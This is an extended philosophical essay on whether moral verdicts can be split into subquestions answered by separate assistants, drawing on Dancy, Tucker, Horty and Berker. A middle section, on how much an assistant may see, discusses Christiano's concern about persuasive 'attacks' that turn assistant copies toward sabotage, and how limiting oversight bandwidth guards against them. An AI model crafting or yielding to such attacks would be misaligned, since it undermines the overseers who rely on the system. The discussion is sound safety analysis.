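When Ana's assistants give the same answers for a free promise and a forced one, nobody who sees only those answers can reach the right verdict in both cases. So the assistants have to learn more about the case. We could send all of them the whole story, write the relevant circumstances into each subquestion, or let them ask follow-up questions before they give a figure. If Moore is right, we also have to ask about combinations of features. Any of these changes could keep Ana away from the neighbour's house, but each either makes the answers depend more on context or adds more questions.

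### Sending everyone the whole case

An assistant who knows why Ben wants the lift can say what Ana's promise counts for in this case. Dancy thinks the only question about the promise's weight that has an answer is how much it counts for here.

The obvious drawback is reading time. Ana's story takes a minute to read, but if ten assistants each receive a hundred-page file, they have a thousand pages to read between them. Nobody can read a hundred pages properly in fifteen minutes. The answers also become harder to check, because anyone checking a step has to read the whole file too.

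Assistants who know the whole story may also count the same thing several times. Suppose Ben's malice makes the outing worse by 4 than the separate figures suggest. Each of the three assistants may reasonably deduct 4 for it. The promise then scores −1, the pleasure −2 and the distress −8, for a total of −11, whereas a single deduction would give −3. Ana should stay at home either way. But if the trip would also deliver urgent medicine worth +10, the totals become −1 and +7, and the triple deduction would wrongly keep Ana at home and leave someone without the medicine. So even well-informed assistants need to know what the others are already taking into account.

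### A free promise to do something permissible

Hooker and others hold that the real reason is a freely made promise to do something permissible, not the bare promise. If they are right, we can ask how much such a promise counts, and the answer should at least have the same sign every time. But a different assistant still has to find out whether Ana made such a promise, and that assistant needs the context.

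Part of that work is easy to separate, since an assistant can find out whether anyone threatened or deceived Ana without knowing much else. It is harder to decide whether she promised something permissible, because that depends on whether she may drive Ben, which is close to the question we started with. To avoid going in a circle, we can ask whether driving him would be permissible if she had promised nothing. It would not be, because the original figures for pleasure and distress give 2 − 4 = −2. The promise therefore doesn't count, and Ana stays at home.

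Now suppose Ben would enjoy himself more, and the assistant scores his pleasure at +5. Without the promise the total is 5 − 4 = +1, so the trip looks permissible. The assistant therefore counts the promise as well, which raises the total to +4. Its error about the pleasure has led it to count a promise that it should have ignored. To prevent this, we would have to rewrite the question about pleasure too, perhaps by asking only about pleasure that is not sadistic.

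The assistants also can no longer all work at once, since whoever scores the promise has to wait for the others to finish. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, notice that weighing in general also has to wait until other questions are settled. Suppose you have promised to meet Emma for lunch and on the way you see Max drowning in a canal. You need to weigh the lunch against the rescue only if you cannot do both, and whether you can do both may depend on further reasons, such as what you believe about the available transport.

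Fuller subquestions also do little to establish how strong a reason is. A freely made promise to water someone's plants and a freely made promise to bring up a friend's orphaned children are both reasons to do what one promised, but they differ greatly in strength.

### Default weights and embedded weights

We can begin with the ordinary answer and then ask whether anything in this case changes it, instead of packing every circumstance into the question. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, gives an exact version of this procedure. Dancy objects to the kitchen-scales model of both reasons and values. Tucker agrees with him that the weight of a reason depends on context, but thinks that a scale can account for this because physical weight depends on context too. Objects weigh less in space than on Earth, and in an example Tucker takes from Cullity, you weigh slightly less when the Moon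 is overhead.

Tucker calls anything that is a reason in at least one context a "ground". Several things determine what a ground weighs in a particular case:

- **Default weight** is the weight the ground has apart from any context.
- **Conditions** (enablers and disablers) determine whether it has any weight in this case.
- **Modifiers** (attenuators and "amplifiers", Tucker's name for intensifiers) change the amount.
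- **Embedded weight** is what the ground weighs once we have taken all of this into account.

Only embedded weights count. We add up the weights of the reasons for the act and, separately, the weights of the reasons for not doing it. On a popular version of the view, the act is permissible if the second total is no greater than the first.

Tucker holds that the same ground, with the same conditions and modifiers, has the same embedded weight wherever it occurs. The weight can therefore depend on context, but only on a limited number of facts about it. Dancy does not accept this limit, but the follow-up questions depend on it. If any fact could change the weight of a promise, an assistant would never know when to stop asking.

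### Bert, Ernie and a restaurant reservation

Tucker uses Bert and Ernie to show how the scale handles reasons that affect one another. If you can benefit only one of them, the benefit counts 10 in favour of acting. If you can benefit both, the total is 18 rather than 20, because each benefit matters a little less when there are more of them. Tucker says that the two benefits attenuate each other, so each has an embedded weight of 9, and these weights add up to 18.

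Scores of 10 and 8 would also total 18, but an equal split is natural when the two benefits are alike. To split the total equally, the assistant who scores Bert's benefit has to ask about Ernie, even though someone else is scoring Ernie's.

Some apparent failures of addition come from adding the wrong weights. The fact that shooting someone would cause pain is a reason not to do it, and so is the fact that it would cause severe pain. But the severe pain includes the pain, so adding both weights counts the pain twice. Similarly, if we weigh the top 60% of a phone and then the bottom 60%, we have weighed the middle 20% twice and have to subtract it once to get the phone's weight. Tucker therefore adds only weights that do not overlap, and only the weights of basic reasons, which do not get their force from other reasons.

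The restriction to basic reasons helps with a variation on the toll bridge in which the restaurant reservation and the film are at the same time. You can do only one of them, and neither is worth the toll of 25, so you should stay at home. Two assistants who scored the film and the restaurant separately would still give them 20 and 15, and you would cross the bridge because the total of 35 exceeds the toll. To prevent this, someone has to ask whether you can do both.

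### Ana's case with follow-up questions

In Ana's case, each assistant now starts with its earlier figure and asks about the facts that most often change that figure. The assistant that scores the promise asks whether anyone forced or tricked Ana into making it, and what the lift is for. The assistant that scores pleasure asks what the person will be enjoying. The assistant that scores distress asks whether the person deserves it or has agreed to it.

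| Fact | Default weight | Answer to the follow-up questions | Weight in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana promised to drive Ben | +3 | She promised freely, but Ben wants the lift in order to frighten someone | 0 |
| Ben will enjoy himself | +2 | He will be enjoying the neighbour's fear | −2 |
| The neighbour will be distressed | −4 | She has done nothing to deserve it and has not agreed to it | −4 |
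| Total | +1 | | −6 |

The total of −6 matches the one we reached earlier by considering the whole case, but this time nobody had to read the whole story.

Tucker's list has no separate role for a fact that reverses a reason. We could add the "flippers" that Berker proposed, or say that the malice disables the pleasure, reducing it to 0, and that malicious enjoyment is a separate ground worth −2. The total is −6 either way, but the second description requires somebody to notice the further ground and score it.

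The follow-up answers can themselves need following up. Suppose the neighbour loves horror films and asked Ben to frighten her on her birthday. Then the purpose of the trip no longer disables the promise, Ben's pleasure is innocent, and her fear may not count against the trip. The total is 3 + 2 + 0 = +5, and Ana should drive him. An assistant who stopped asking after hearing that Ben wanted to frighten someone would have wrongly concluded that she should not.

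### Where does the +3 come from?

Tucker infers the weights of reasons from verdicts, because we are usually surer whether an act is permissible than how much each reason weighs. If you must choose between enjoying a cookie and saving five lives, you have to save the lives, so the reason to save them weighs more than the reason to enjoy the cookie. In a wide range of cases we are also permitted to sacrifice a great deal to save five people, which suggests that saving them has a large default weight. Tucker admits that this last inference is more tentative. If we overlook an amplifier that was present in all the cases we considered, we will credit saving the lives with weight that came from the amplifier.

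Dalia Drai objects that this makes the theory too easy to defend, because its defenders can answer any counterexample by inventing suitable conditions and modifiers. Tucker replies that a modifier which explains one case has consequences for many others, and that we can have independent grounds for preferring one explanation.

Suppose a man can save either his wife or two strangers, and we think that he may save his wife. The marriage might be an additional reason, as weighty as another life, or it might amplify his reason to save her. If it were an additional reason, he might think that he should save the strangers if he would lose only his wife, but that he may save her because he would also lose his marriage. Tucker finds this comical, and concludes that the marriage is better understood as an amplifier. This seems right, though most choices between conditions, modifiers and reasons can't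 be tested so clearly.

Drai also argues that if we learn the weights of the parts from verdicts about the whole, we cannot then use the weights to reach those verdicts. Tucker answers that scientists can see that there is a table in the room without first recognising the electrons that compose it. They infer how electrons behave from things they can observe more directly.

That is a good defence of the theory, since weights could explain verdicts even if we discover the verdicts first. It helps Ana less, because she wanted to use the parts to reach a verdict she did not yet have. She can use the weights only if they come from other cases in which the verdict was clear. A designer could collect many clear verdicts about promises and look for the default weight and conditions that best fit them. But if none of those cases involved a promise to help with something cruel, the follow-up questions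 will not include one about the purpose of the trip.

### Rules that cancel other rules

John Horty's theory of reasons does not use numerical weights. It builds on default logic, which computer scientists developed for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty describes a default as a rule such as "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety can fly". When the first half is true, it is a reason to accept the second half. Some defaults have priority over others, so if Tweety is a penguin, the rule that penguins cannot fly defeats the rule that birds can.

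A reason can also lose its force without being outweighed. In an example from Nair and Horty, Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird, and Rachael tells you that Eric is unreliable about birds. You can no longer rely on what Eric said, although Rachael has given you no reason to think that Tweety is not a bird. Horty represents this with a rule whose conclusion is that another rule is excluded from consideration. He applies the same method to a dilemma from Raz, in which Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school and has promised to consider only his son's interests. The harm to public education is a reason against the school, but the promise excludes it from Colin's deliberation, however serious it is.

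Ana's case needs at least three rules:

- The promise rule: if Ana promised to drive Ben, she should drive him.
- The distress rule: if the trip will distress someone, she should not drive him.
- The purpose rule: if the trip is meant to frighten someone, the promise rule is out of play.

We reach a verdict by finding a stable set of rules, one that contains exactly the rules that qualify if we accept the set. A rule qualifies if its condition is true, nothing in the set excludes it, and neither the set nor a stronger rule that hasn't been excluded supports the opposite conclusion. Here the only stable set consists of the distress rule and the purpose rule, so Ana should stay at home. This is so even if promises normally have priority over distress, because the promise rule is excluded.

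If the neighbour asked Ben to frighten her, we can add a rule that stops both the distress rule and the purpose rule from applying. The promise rule then applies again, so Ana should drive. Horty's own example is a drug that makes everything look red, and a second drug that is its antidote.

Horty also uses the logic to ask whether disabling a reason is an extreme way of weakening it, as Dancy and others have suggested. Suppose a captain orders you to do something, a major orders you not to, and a colonel tells you to ignore the major. If the colonel's order worked by pushing the major's order below some threshold of importance, the captain's order, which ranks below the major's, would fall below the threshold too. But you should clearly obey the captain. Tucker's scale seems to avoid the problem, because the weight of the major's order can drop to zero without affecting the weight of the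 captain's.

Default logic has more trouble with reasons that add up. On Horty's definition, one strong rule can defeat several weaker ones separately, and the weaker ones cannot be combined against it. In the toll bridge example, the toll defeats the film and the restaurant separately, so on this definition you should stay at home even when there is time for both. Nair and Horty list this accumulation of reasons among the topics that existing formal theories omit or treat inadequately.

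The logic also does not always produce a single verdict. Nixon was a Quaker, which is a reason to think that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which is a reason to think that he was not. If neither rule has priority, there are two stable sets with opposite conclusions. Thomason (2012), in a review of Horty's *Reasons as Defaults*, explains that when this happens in ethics, one can either accept that a person may have conflicting obligations or accept only the obligations that all the sets support.

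An earlier paper by Horty, also called *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), applies the logic to Dancy's argument from holism to particularism. The more pressing question for Ana is how anyone would learn the rules. Thomason points out that a default's failure may be evidence against the rule or just an exception to it, and doubts that anyone has a good account of the difference.

It is also unclear how far we can trust a default when nobody has asked a follow-up question. One suggestion is that promises are default reasons because they count in favour when circumstances are normal. Vayrynen (2004) argues in *Particularism and Default Reasons* that even if this is right, it does not tell us how general such reasons are, because that depends on what the world happens to be like. In a town where most promises are extorted, +3 could be the right default for a promise and still be wrong for most promises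 made there.

### Asking about combinations

If Moore is right, we have to keep the original answers and add a question about Ben's being pleased at the neighbour's distress. The answer to that question is −4, which brings the total from +1 to −3.

To get from −3 to the −6 in the table, we need a further −3 to cancel the promise. Adding it extends Moore's method from values to reasons. This −3 belongs to the promise, the pleasure and the distress together. It does not belong to the promise and the pleasure alone, because a promise to drive Ben to a film he will enjoy is a good reason to drive him. Nor does it belong to the promise and the distress alone, because Ana might have promised to drive him to the neighbour's house to break some bad news, and that promise would still be a reason to drive him. The sum is then 3 + 2 − 4 − 4 − 3 = −6, and someone who asked about every pair of features,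 but not about all three together, would have missed the final −3.

The question must also specify how the features are connected, since it matters that Ben is pleased *because* the neighbour is distressed. The same features can be connected in different ways, so there are more wholes to ask about than combinations of features.

The developers of amplification have considered interactions. In OpenAI's *Amplifying AI training*, a person who splits up a task can ask how some of the pieces "might interact", and coordinates the assembly of the answers. One of the smallest subtasks is to say whether a line in a log file is suspicious. A failed login and a successful login from another country a minute later may each look innocent alone, but together they look suspicious. Somebody has to show an assistant that pair, though, and a file of 1,000 lines contains 499,500 pairs.

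In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano describes a more worrying combination, in which the system first asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions seem harmless. But the first answer will inevitably be imperfect, and in answering the second question the system pursues that imperfect account of the user's values as effectively as it can. The resulting behaviour may no longer be cooperative, even though every assistant was trying to help. Christiano concludes that the people who split the questions need to understand which combinations are dangerous, and not just be sensible.

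### Forty-five pairs and 512 settings

Suppose that ten yes-or-no features might matter to a case. They form 1,013 combinations of two or more (the 1,024 possible selections, minus the empty one and the ten single features). If any of these combinations might have a value of its own, a follower of Moore has 1,013 further questions to ask about a case in which all ten features are present.

On Dancy's view, the weight of one feature may depend on which of the other nine are present, so each feature has 2⁹ = 512 possible settings. Recording the weight of every feature in every setting would take 10 × 512 = 5,120 answers, five times as many as judging each of the 1,024 possible cases as a whole.

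These figures are less of a problem for someone deciding a single case, because only one of the 512 settings is the actual one. Each assistant needs just one answer about its own feature, but it has to know which of the other features are present. That again means sending most of the case with every subquestion.

Follow-up questions save work only if each feature interacts with few others. If there are ten features and the weight of each depends on at most four others, there are at most 2⁴ = 16 settings of those others to consider for each feature, instead of 2⁹ = 512, and 160 answers cover all ten features. A single case needs only ten initial questions and at most forty follow-up questions. If each feature interacts with only two others, and only in pairs, a follower of Moore has at most ten combinations to ask about.

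Whether moral reasons are like this depends on whether the list of conditions keeps growing, as Dancy fears, or stops at three or four, as Berker suggests in *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons*. For promises, the list might be coercion, deception, a wrongful purpose, and release by the person who was promised. *Ethics without reasons?* similarly argues that any plausible particularism based on Dancy's holism will be close to generalism.

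Berker seems right about individual cases, but an assistant needs more than that. A philosopher considering the stolen book can see the whole example and picks out the theft because it obviously matters, whereas an assistant has to know in advance that theft is worth asking about. Three or four conditions might be enough in every case but differ from case to case, so the list of questions an assistant might need is far longer than the list that matters for Ana. Dancy can also point to examples like the horror-loving neighbour, where a further fact restores a reason that another fact had disabled.

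One compromise is to have a single person read the whole case and mark anything unusual, so that the assistants can rely on their defaults wherever nothing is marked. This requires one full reading instead of ten, but the verdict then depends heavily on one person who can see everything, which the method was meant to avoid.

### How much may an assistant see?

Christiano wants to keep subquestions small partly because he worries about what he calls attacks, messages that make an assistant stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Adding more assistants does not help, because they are copies of the same person and the same argument will persuade them all. But if the subquestions are simple enough, they may leave no room for an attack.

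He estimates that ten people could produce about two million test questions a year, and that with some effort to make the questions dangerous, one could check whether a hundred million random questions contain an attack. He would feel fairly safe relying on a hundred million questions being free of attacks, but not 10³⁰. A hundred million is not very many, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words already allows that many two-word phrases.

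People who discuss the proposal therefore distinguish two kinds of oversight. In high-bandwidth oversight, a person looks at as much of the material as the time allows, whether that is fifteen minutes or a day. In low-bandwidth oversight, a person answers only questions from a fixed and fairly small set, and passes other material on without reading it. Since the set is fixed, one could in principle record the person's answer to every question and use that list instead of the person. Christiano's argument about attacks supports low-bandwidth oversight, and success with the high-bandwidth kind would not show that the low-bandwidth kind works.

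Sending the whole case with every subquestion is possible only with high-bandwidth oversight. With low-bandwidth oversight, follow-up questions have a better chance of supplying the context. Christiano calculates that if each question splits into 16 subquestions, a subquestion must omit about five bits of information to count as simpler than the question it came from. Five bits is the information in the answers to five yes-or-no questions when yes and no are equally likely for each.

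If Ana's case has ten features, each as likely to be present as absent, a subquestion can therefore mention only five of them. That leaves just enough room for the promise and four conditions. Berker's estimate suggests that four conditions will do, but if Dancy is right about how the list grows, the promise question will not fit. The exact numbers don't deserve much weight, because Christiano himself expects someone to find a better measure of complexity, and the features of real cases are not independent coin tosses. But the calculation shows that Christiano's subquestions have to leave out some context in order to be safe.

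### Translating a sentence in pieces

Even if the subquestions pass on every relevant fact, they may not draw on everything the assistants know. Christiano credits Wei Dai with the example of translation. Someone who has learned French from many examples may be able to translate a sentence but not explain how she does it. She can use this knowledge only by reading the sentence, so if no translator sees the whole sentence, some of the knowledge goes unused.

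Christiano accepts this but proposes to go on splitting tasks. He expects the translation to get worse. After enough rounds, he says, the system may contain no knowledge of French and may only be able to recommend consulting a dictionary.

In his paper on organic unities, Dancy extends his view of value to meaning, and arrives at a form of particularism about what words contribute to sentences. "Light" contributes different things to "a light suitcase" and "a light blue suitcase". Perhaps a word has a default meaning that the rest of the sentence can change, much as a promise has a default weight. This could answer the objection that words must contribute something fixed because we understand sentences we have never met before.

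Follow-up questions would help a translator who sees only the word "light". She could ask whether the next word is a colour. She would find it much harder to think of questions that would tell her whether the sentence was sarcastic, though she might notice the sarcasm at once if she read the whole sentence.

Moral judgment may be similar. Tucker's method relies on the fact that we are often surer about whole acts than about the weights of reasons. We would expect this if people mostly learned to judge acts from complete cases. A person who hears the story of Ben and the neighbour immediately sees that something is wrong. She might not see it if she received the promise, the pleasure and the distress as separate entries on a form.

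Defenders of splitting can reply that explicit reasoning often improves on intuition, as it does in long multiplication, and is easier for other people to check. Even perception may be easier to split than it looks. Suppose two people disagree about whether a picture shows a cat, and have to convince a judge who can look at only one pixel of it. One of them says the animal has pointed ears, and supports this with a claim about where two lines meet. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, and the judge looks at that. If the honest person can usually win, the judge can usually reach the right answer without seeing the rest of the picture. But both people arguing can see the whole picture, which is how they know which details to mention.

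Christiano hopes that a group which has lost some of its knowledge could still be clever enough to get it from elsewhere, including from human experts. He admits that this involves a trade-off, since whatever the group consults might also mislead it. The experts would be people who speak both languages in the case of translation, and people with good moral judgment in the case of Ana's question. If that judgment works only on complete cases, the group would have to describe the whole case to them.

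## Must there be a rule for combining the answers?

Even if the follow-up questions work and every assistant returns the right figure for Ana's case, someone still has to turn those figures into a verdict. Dancy and other particularists deny that any general rule can do this. They hold that the way reasons combine varies from case to case, just as the reasons themselves do, and that no finite statement captures it.

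This goes further than saying that addition fails. Addition fails for the bomb with two switches, even though the bomb follows a very simple rule. If these particularists are right, even a very complicated formula will sometimes give the wrong verdict from correct figures.

### Facts, reasons and verdicts

The picture of morality that Berker finds behind this debate has three levels:

| Level | Ana's case |
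|---|---|
| Plain facts | Ana promised to drive Ben, who will enjoy frightening his neighbour |
| Reasons | Promise 0, pleasure −2, distress −4 |
| Verdict | It would be wrong to drive him |

The facts determine the reasons, and the reasons determine the verdict. Holism is about the first step, while the claim about combining is about the second.

Berker calls whatever connects reasons to verdicts the "combinatorial function". Its input is the valence and weight of every reason in a situation, and its output is the rightness or wrongness of each available act. There is only one such function, even if reasons seem to combine differently in different cases. Similarly, "add the two numbers if both are even, and otherwise multiply them" is a single function because it gives exactly one output for each pair of numbers, even though it uses both addition and multiplication.

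Particularists who accept the three levels must therefore accept that the function exists. They deny that anyone could write it down in a finite form, a denial Berker calls noncombinatorialism. Functions with no finite formula are common in mathematics. There are only as many finite formulas as whole numbers, but a larger infinity of ways to label infinitely many cases "right" or "wrong", so most of those labellings have no formula.

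The strict claim holds only if there are infinitely many cases. If there were never more than ten reasons, each with a whole-number weight between −5 and +5, there would be 11¹⁰ possible lists, or about 26 billion. A table with a row for each list would be finite, though nobody could fill it in. Ana needs a rule short enough to write down, and it is easier to believe that no rule that short exists. *Moral reasoning without rules* argues that usable rules mention only a few factors, while the factors that matter are numerous and interact unpredictably.

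It can also be hard to tell whether an irregularity lies in how reasons combine or in their weights, as with Ross's view of conflicting duties. In *Reasons and Moral Principles*, Väyrynen (2018) takes Ross to mean that reasons combine in ways too complex for principles. Berker takes him to mean that only the weights vary, and that we can simply add them once we know them. Ross's verdicts would be the same on either reading. But if Berker is right, a formula could finish Ana's procedure, as long as the assistants had seen enough of the case to get the weights right.

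### Exceptions that follow a rule

Holism does not make moral principles impossible, though Dancy admits that he has sometimes been rash enough to claim that it does. Schroeder (2007) points out in *A Matter of Principle* that an exceptionless generalisation only has to sort the possible cases into those where a feature is a reason for an act, those where it is a reason against and those where it is neither. The feature can change valence, as holism requires, and the rule for sorting the cases may still be quite simple.

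Väyrynen's example is the principle that a promise to do something is necessarily a reason to do it, unless someone obtained the promise by deception or duress. Duress is a disabler in this principle but not in Hooker's principle about free promises, though both give the same result in every case.

Ridge and McKeever's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offers Kant as a historical example. His supreme principle, the categorical imperative, requires people to act only on maxims that they could will as universal law. He arguably thought that the happiness an act would bring counts in its favour when the happiness and the means to it are consistent with this principle, and otherwise counts for nothing. So Kant seems to have treated happiness as a reason that depends on context, even though he defended a supreme moral principle.

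Dancy replies that such principles would be "cosmic accidents". If nothing in the nature of reasons requires them to behave the same way from case to case, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for a list of principles to capture how they all behave. Ridge and McKeever answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good simply is being non-malicious pleasure, then pleasure is good in some cases and not in others, but it is no accident that a principle can specify which.

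This reply shows that holism and principles can fit together without coincidence, but not that they do, since few people think that goodness is just non-malicious pleasure. Schroeder suspects that Dancy is less concerned to reject generalisations than to reject the idea that every reason derives from something that is a reason in its own right, whatever the circumstances. Someone can reject that idea and still believe in exceptionless rules.

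An accidental regularity would serve Ana as well as a necessary one in the cases where it held, but it would give her no reason to trust the rule in an unfamiliar case.

All of this concerns the step from facts to reasons. Someone could think that nobody can codify how reasons change valence, and still add the reasons up once they are known. So particularists need a separate argument about how reasons combine. Dancy illustrates how reasons can fail to add up with a joke about a New York restaurant where the food is terrible and the portions are too small. Each is supposed to be a reason not to go, but the second makes things better, because there is less terrible food to eat. Lechler (2012) objects in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?* that if the food is terrible, small portions do not seem to be a reason against going at all.

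### What does "counts against" mean?

Berker argues that particularists who accept both holism and noncombinatorialism cannot explain what it means for a fact to count in favour of an act. He compares reasons to gravity. In Newton's theory, the pull of one body on another depends only on their masses and the distance between them, and the total force on a body is the sum of the separate pulls.

Now imagine a physics in which each pull also depends, in no regular way, on every other body, and no formula gives the total. Suppose someone tells us that the Moon is pulling a ship eastwards. We could not conclude that the ship would move east if nothing else acted on it, or that it would drift further west if the Moon disappeared. We could not even conclude that the Moon makes the total force more easterly, so it is hard to see what we have learned.

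Berker thinks the usual explanations of what a reason is fail in the same way. Holists already reject one of them, that a reason is whatever would decide the matter if nothing else were relevant. One could instead define a reason as something whose removal would weaken the case for the act. In Dancy's own counterexample, friendship is a reason to do a friend a favour, but it might be even better to do the favour for someone who is not a friend, so removing the friendship could strengthen the case.

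A more promising explanation is that a reason for an act contributes to its being right. But whether it does depends on how reasons combine. Suppose there are just two reasons, with weights r₁ = −3 and r₂ = +1. The formulas below are Berker's, with invented numbers.

| How the total is calculated | Total | Does r₁ lower the total whenever it is negative? |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ + r₂ | −2 | Yes |
| r₁³ + r₂ | −26 | Yes |
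| r₁² + r₂ | +10 | No, it raises it |
| r₁ × r₂ | −3 | Only if r₂ is positive |

If we square r₁, a reason against the act improves the case for it, and there is no point in calling it a reason against. Berker calls a combinatorial function "quasi-additive" if every reason moves the total in its own direction, as in the top two rows. Most possible functions are not quasi-additive. Particularists need theirs to be, but they also say that nobody can state it, so Berker asks how they could know that it is. He compares them to someone who insists that an infinite decimal cannot be reduced to any formula, but is sure that a one never directly follows a zero in it.

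Lechler replies that a function can be quasi-additive even if nobody can state it. Perhaps we should add the reasons in some cases, and in others double the weight of the reasons against before adding, with no finite rule for telling which cases are which. Reasons against would lower the total either way. Lechler also argues that particularists do not need to know the whole function. If reasons have moved the total in their own direction in every case so far, that is some evidence that they always do.

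In the doubling example, a reason in favour can make the case worse. On the three-level picture, the reasons alone determine the verdict, so they must also determine when to double. Suppose there is a single reason of −2, and adding a reason of +1 triggers the doubling. The total then falls from −2 to 1 − 4 = −3, even though the new reason counts in favour. Berker raises much the same problem for a function that subtracts 500 from the total whenever one of the reasons has a weight of exactly 10.

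Lechler gives a better answer by distinguishing two contributions that the same fact can make. Suppose you are choosing between a bar with live music, which you like, and a bar with none. You learn that the musicians are bad, and then that they play folk music. You don't particularly like folk music, but bad playing bothers you less in folk than in other music. In invented numbers, the live music counts +4 and the bad playing −6, for a total of −2. The folk music counts −1 and also changes the count for the bad playing from −6 to −4, so the new total is 4 − 4 − 1 = −1.

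Here a further reason against going to the bar makes going there look less bad. It is still a reason against going because its direct contribution is −1, and it improves the total only because it is also an attenuator.

This gives "counts against" a clear meaning again, but it makes noncombinatorialism less plausible. Once we adjust the weights, as on Tucker's scale, we can combine the figures in the bar example by adding them. The irregularity is in the weights, and holists already accepted that weights depend on context. Neither the restaurant nor the bar is a convincing case in which all the adjusted weights are right and no rule can combine them.

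Particularists could give up noncombinatorialism and keep holism. Berker doubts that many would want to, because they would then have to discuss which principle of combination is correct. Even if reasons add up, for example, particularists would still have to ask whether the right act is the one with the highest total or any act whose total is high enough.

Berker suggests that dropping the middle level, the separate reasons, would be truer to the spirit of particularism. The whole situation would then make an act right or wrong directly. For Ana this would be worse than having no rule for combining the answers, because there might be no correct answer about what her promise counts for, even in this case. Dropping the separate reasons would also deprive particularists of their main arguments, which are about how reasons work.

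### Learning the word "right"

If the middle level is the problem, perhaps there is a rule that goes directly from the facts to the verdict. Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that two acts cannot differ morally unless they or their surroundings also differ in some non-moral way. Philosophers call this the supervenience of the moral on the non-moral. If Ana would be wrong to drive Ben, anyone in exactly the same situation would be wrong to do the same.

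Supervenience guarantees that there is a function from complete descriptions to verdicts, because two acts with the same complete description cannot deserve different verdicts. But nobody could use this function. A complete description includes a huge number of irrelevant facts, such as the act's having taken place east of Hollywood (an example from an earlier survey by Väyrynen), and it may be too long for a human being to think about. We also cannot work out any of the verdicts from supervenience alone. Once we have judged one case, we can judge its exact duplicates, but Ana will never meet an exact duplicate.

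Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defend a more useful claim in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with a judgment that changes as we learn more. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and decide it was right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first judgment.

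People learn to use the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this is possible only if right acts fit some pattern that we could in principle describe in non-moral terms. Otherwise, learners would have nothing to pick up from the examples.

Dancy replies in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that people can learn to use a word without finding anything common to all its uses. Competent English speakers understand "and" in "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder", "the smoke rose higher and higher", and "And what do you think you are doing?", said to a child who is playing downstairs in the middle of the night. Dancy thinks these uses need not share a core meaning. Speakers know a range of contributions that "and" can make, and this helps them understand new ones. Similarly, an experienced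 moral judge knows a range of differences that cruelty can make to a case.

Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication* also defends particularists, arguing that Jackson and his colleagues have made no compelling case against the view that moral terms have no descriptive "shape".

Dancy's example is a good answer to anyone who expects all right acts to share a single feature. It is less effective against the claim that there is some finite pattern, however untidy. Children learn to use "and" within a few years, and language models have learned to use it too, so a finite system can evidently do it. But a language model may use billions of numbers to do so, and nobody can turn those into a short rule. At most, the argument from learning shows that there is something regular for a person or a machine to pick up, not that anyone could write it down.

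*Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014) quotes McKeever and Ridge's view that a person of practical wisdom has internalised a "finite and manageable set" of exceptionless principles that covers all of morality. Critics answer that people regularly gain knowledge in other areas without such principles, and that even wise people may fail in completely new circumstances.

Even if there is a simple pattern, it may not help with combining the answers. People learn the word "right" by hearing about promises, rescues and deaths, not lists of scored reasons. The pattern they learn may connect whole cases with verdicts, which is of little use to someone who has only the scores.

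### Who combines Ana's answers?

A formula for the last step is a finite rule. If noncombinatorialism is true, every such formula gives the wrong verdict in some possible case, even when the assistants have identified and weighed all the reasons correctly. A more elaborate formula may reduce the number of errors but cannot remove them all. The errors might be confined to bizarre cases that never arise, but Ana cannot tell from noncombinatorialism whether they are.

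She could instead ask a person to read the answers and decide. That person does not need to be able to state a rule, but what they are shown matters. If they receive only the figures 0, −2 and −4, they can do little except add the numbers. If they know that the figures stand for a promise, a malicious pleasure and an innocent person's distress, they can compare the case with others they understand. Knowing how the three are connected would help them even more. On the three-level picture, a complete list of reasons already determines the verdict, but that does not help someone who has no rule for getting from the list to the verdict.

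An AI model could also take this role. Strictly speaking, a model is a finite program, so it applies a finite rule to its input. If noncombinatorialism is true, that rule gets some possible cases wrong. The same is presumably true of a human brain, so judgment is no more guaranteed than a formula to give the right verdict in every case. Its advantage is that a person or a model can learn from complete cases without anyone having to write down the lessons, and can respond to facts that nobody thought to score.

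Someone committed to factored cognition might want to split the last step too. One assistant could combine the first two reasons and pass the result to another, who adds the third. This works for addition, because the running total contains everything the next assistant needs. It also works for some non-additive rules. If a bomb with ten switches goes off whenever an odd number have been flipped, each assistant only has to pass on whether the number flipped so far is odd or even.

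In the bar example, passing on a running total does not work. An assistant who receives the total of −2 and then counts −1 because the music is folk will return −3. The correct total is −1, but to work that out the assistant would have to know that the −2 included −6 for bad playing. According to Lechler, Dancy thinks of practical reasoning as a gradual process in which each new consideration can change the weight of earlier ones. One person can reason like this because she remembers the earlier considerations.

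With enough information passed along, the assistants could handle the folk music correctly. But if there is no finite rule for combining reasons, no fixed scheme for splitting the last step can be right in every case. This is clearest with low-bandwidth oversight, where a list of recorded answers could replace the people. That list and the instructions for splitting would together be a finite rule. With high-bandwidth oversight, each assistant can use judgment, but an assistant who sees only some of the reasons cannot judge how they combine with the rest.

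People can still divide up the earlier work. Assistants can find out the separate facts and report them to one person, who reads everything and decides. They can also include their own scores, as long as she treats these as advice and is free to depart from the total.

This arrangement depends on how much one person or model can take in. The reports on Ana's case would fit on a page. If the case came with a thousand-page file, the assistants would have to summarise their parts of it, and each would have to guess which details mattered in light of the parts they had not read.

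## Do people's own moral judgments add up feature by feature?

Whoever decides Ana's case from the reports will combine them the way people ordinarily combine moral considerations. Psychologists have been measuring this since around 1970. Their experiments can show how closely a sum of the considerations matches the verdicts people reach when they see a whole case, but they cannot show that people combine reasons correctly.

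In the basic design, an experimenter takes, say, five bad deeds and five others, makes all 25 pairs, and asks people to judge each pair. If people add, replacing one deed with a worse one lowers the rating by the same amount, whatever the other deed is. On a graph with one line for each deed in the first set, the lines are parallel. Much of this work draws on Norman Anderson's information integration theory, which proposes that people give each piece of information a value and then combine the values by a simple rule, typically an average.

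### Pocketing a tip and poisoning a dog

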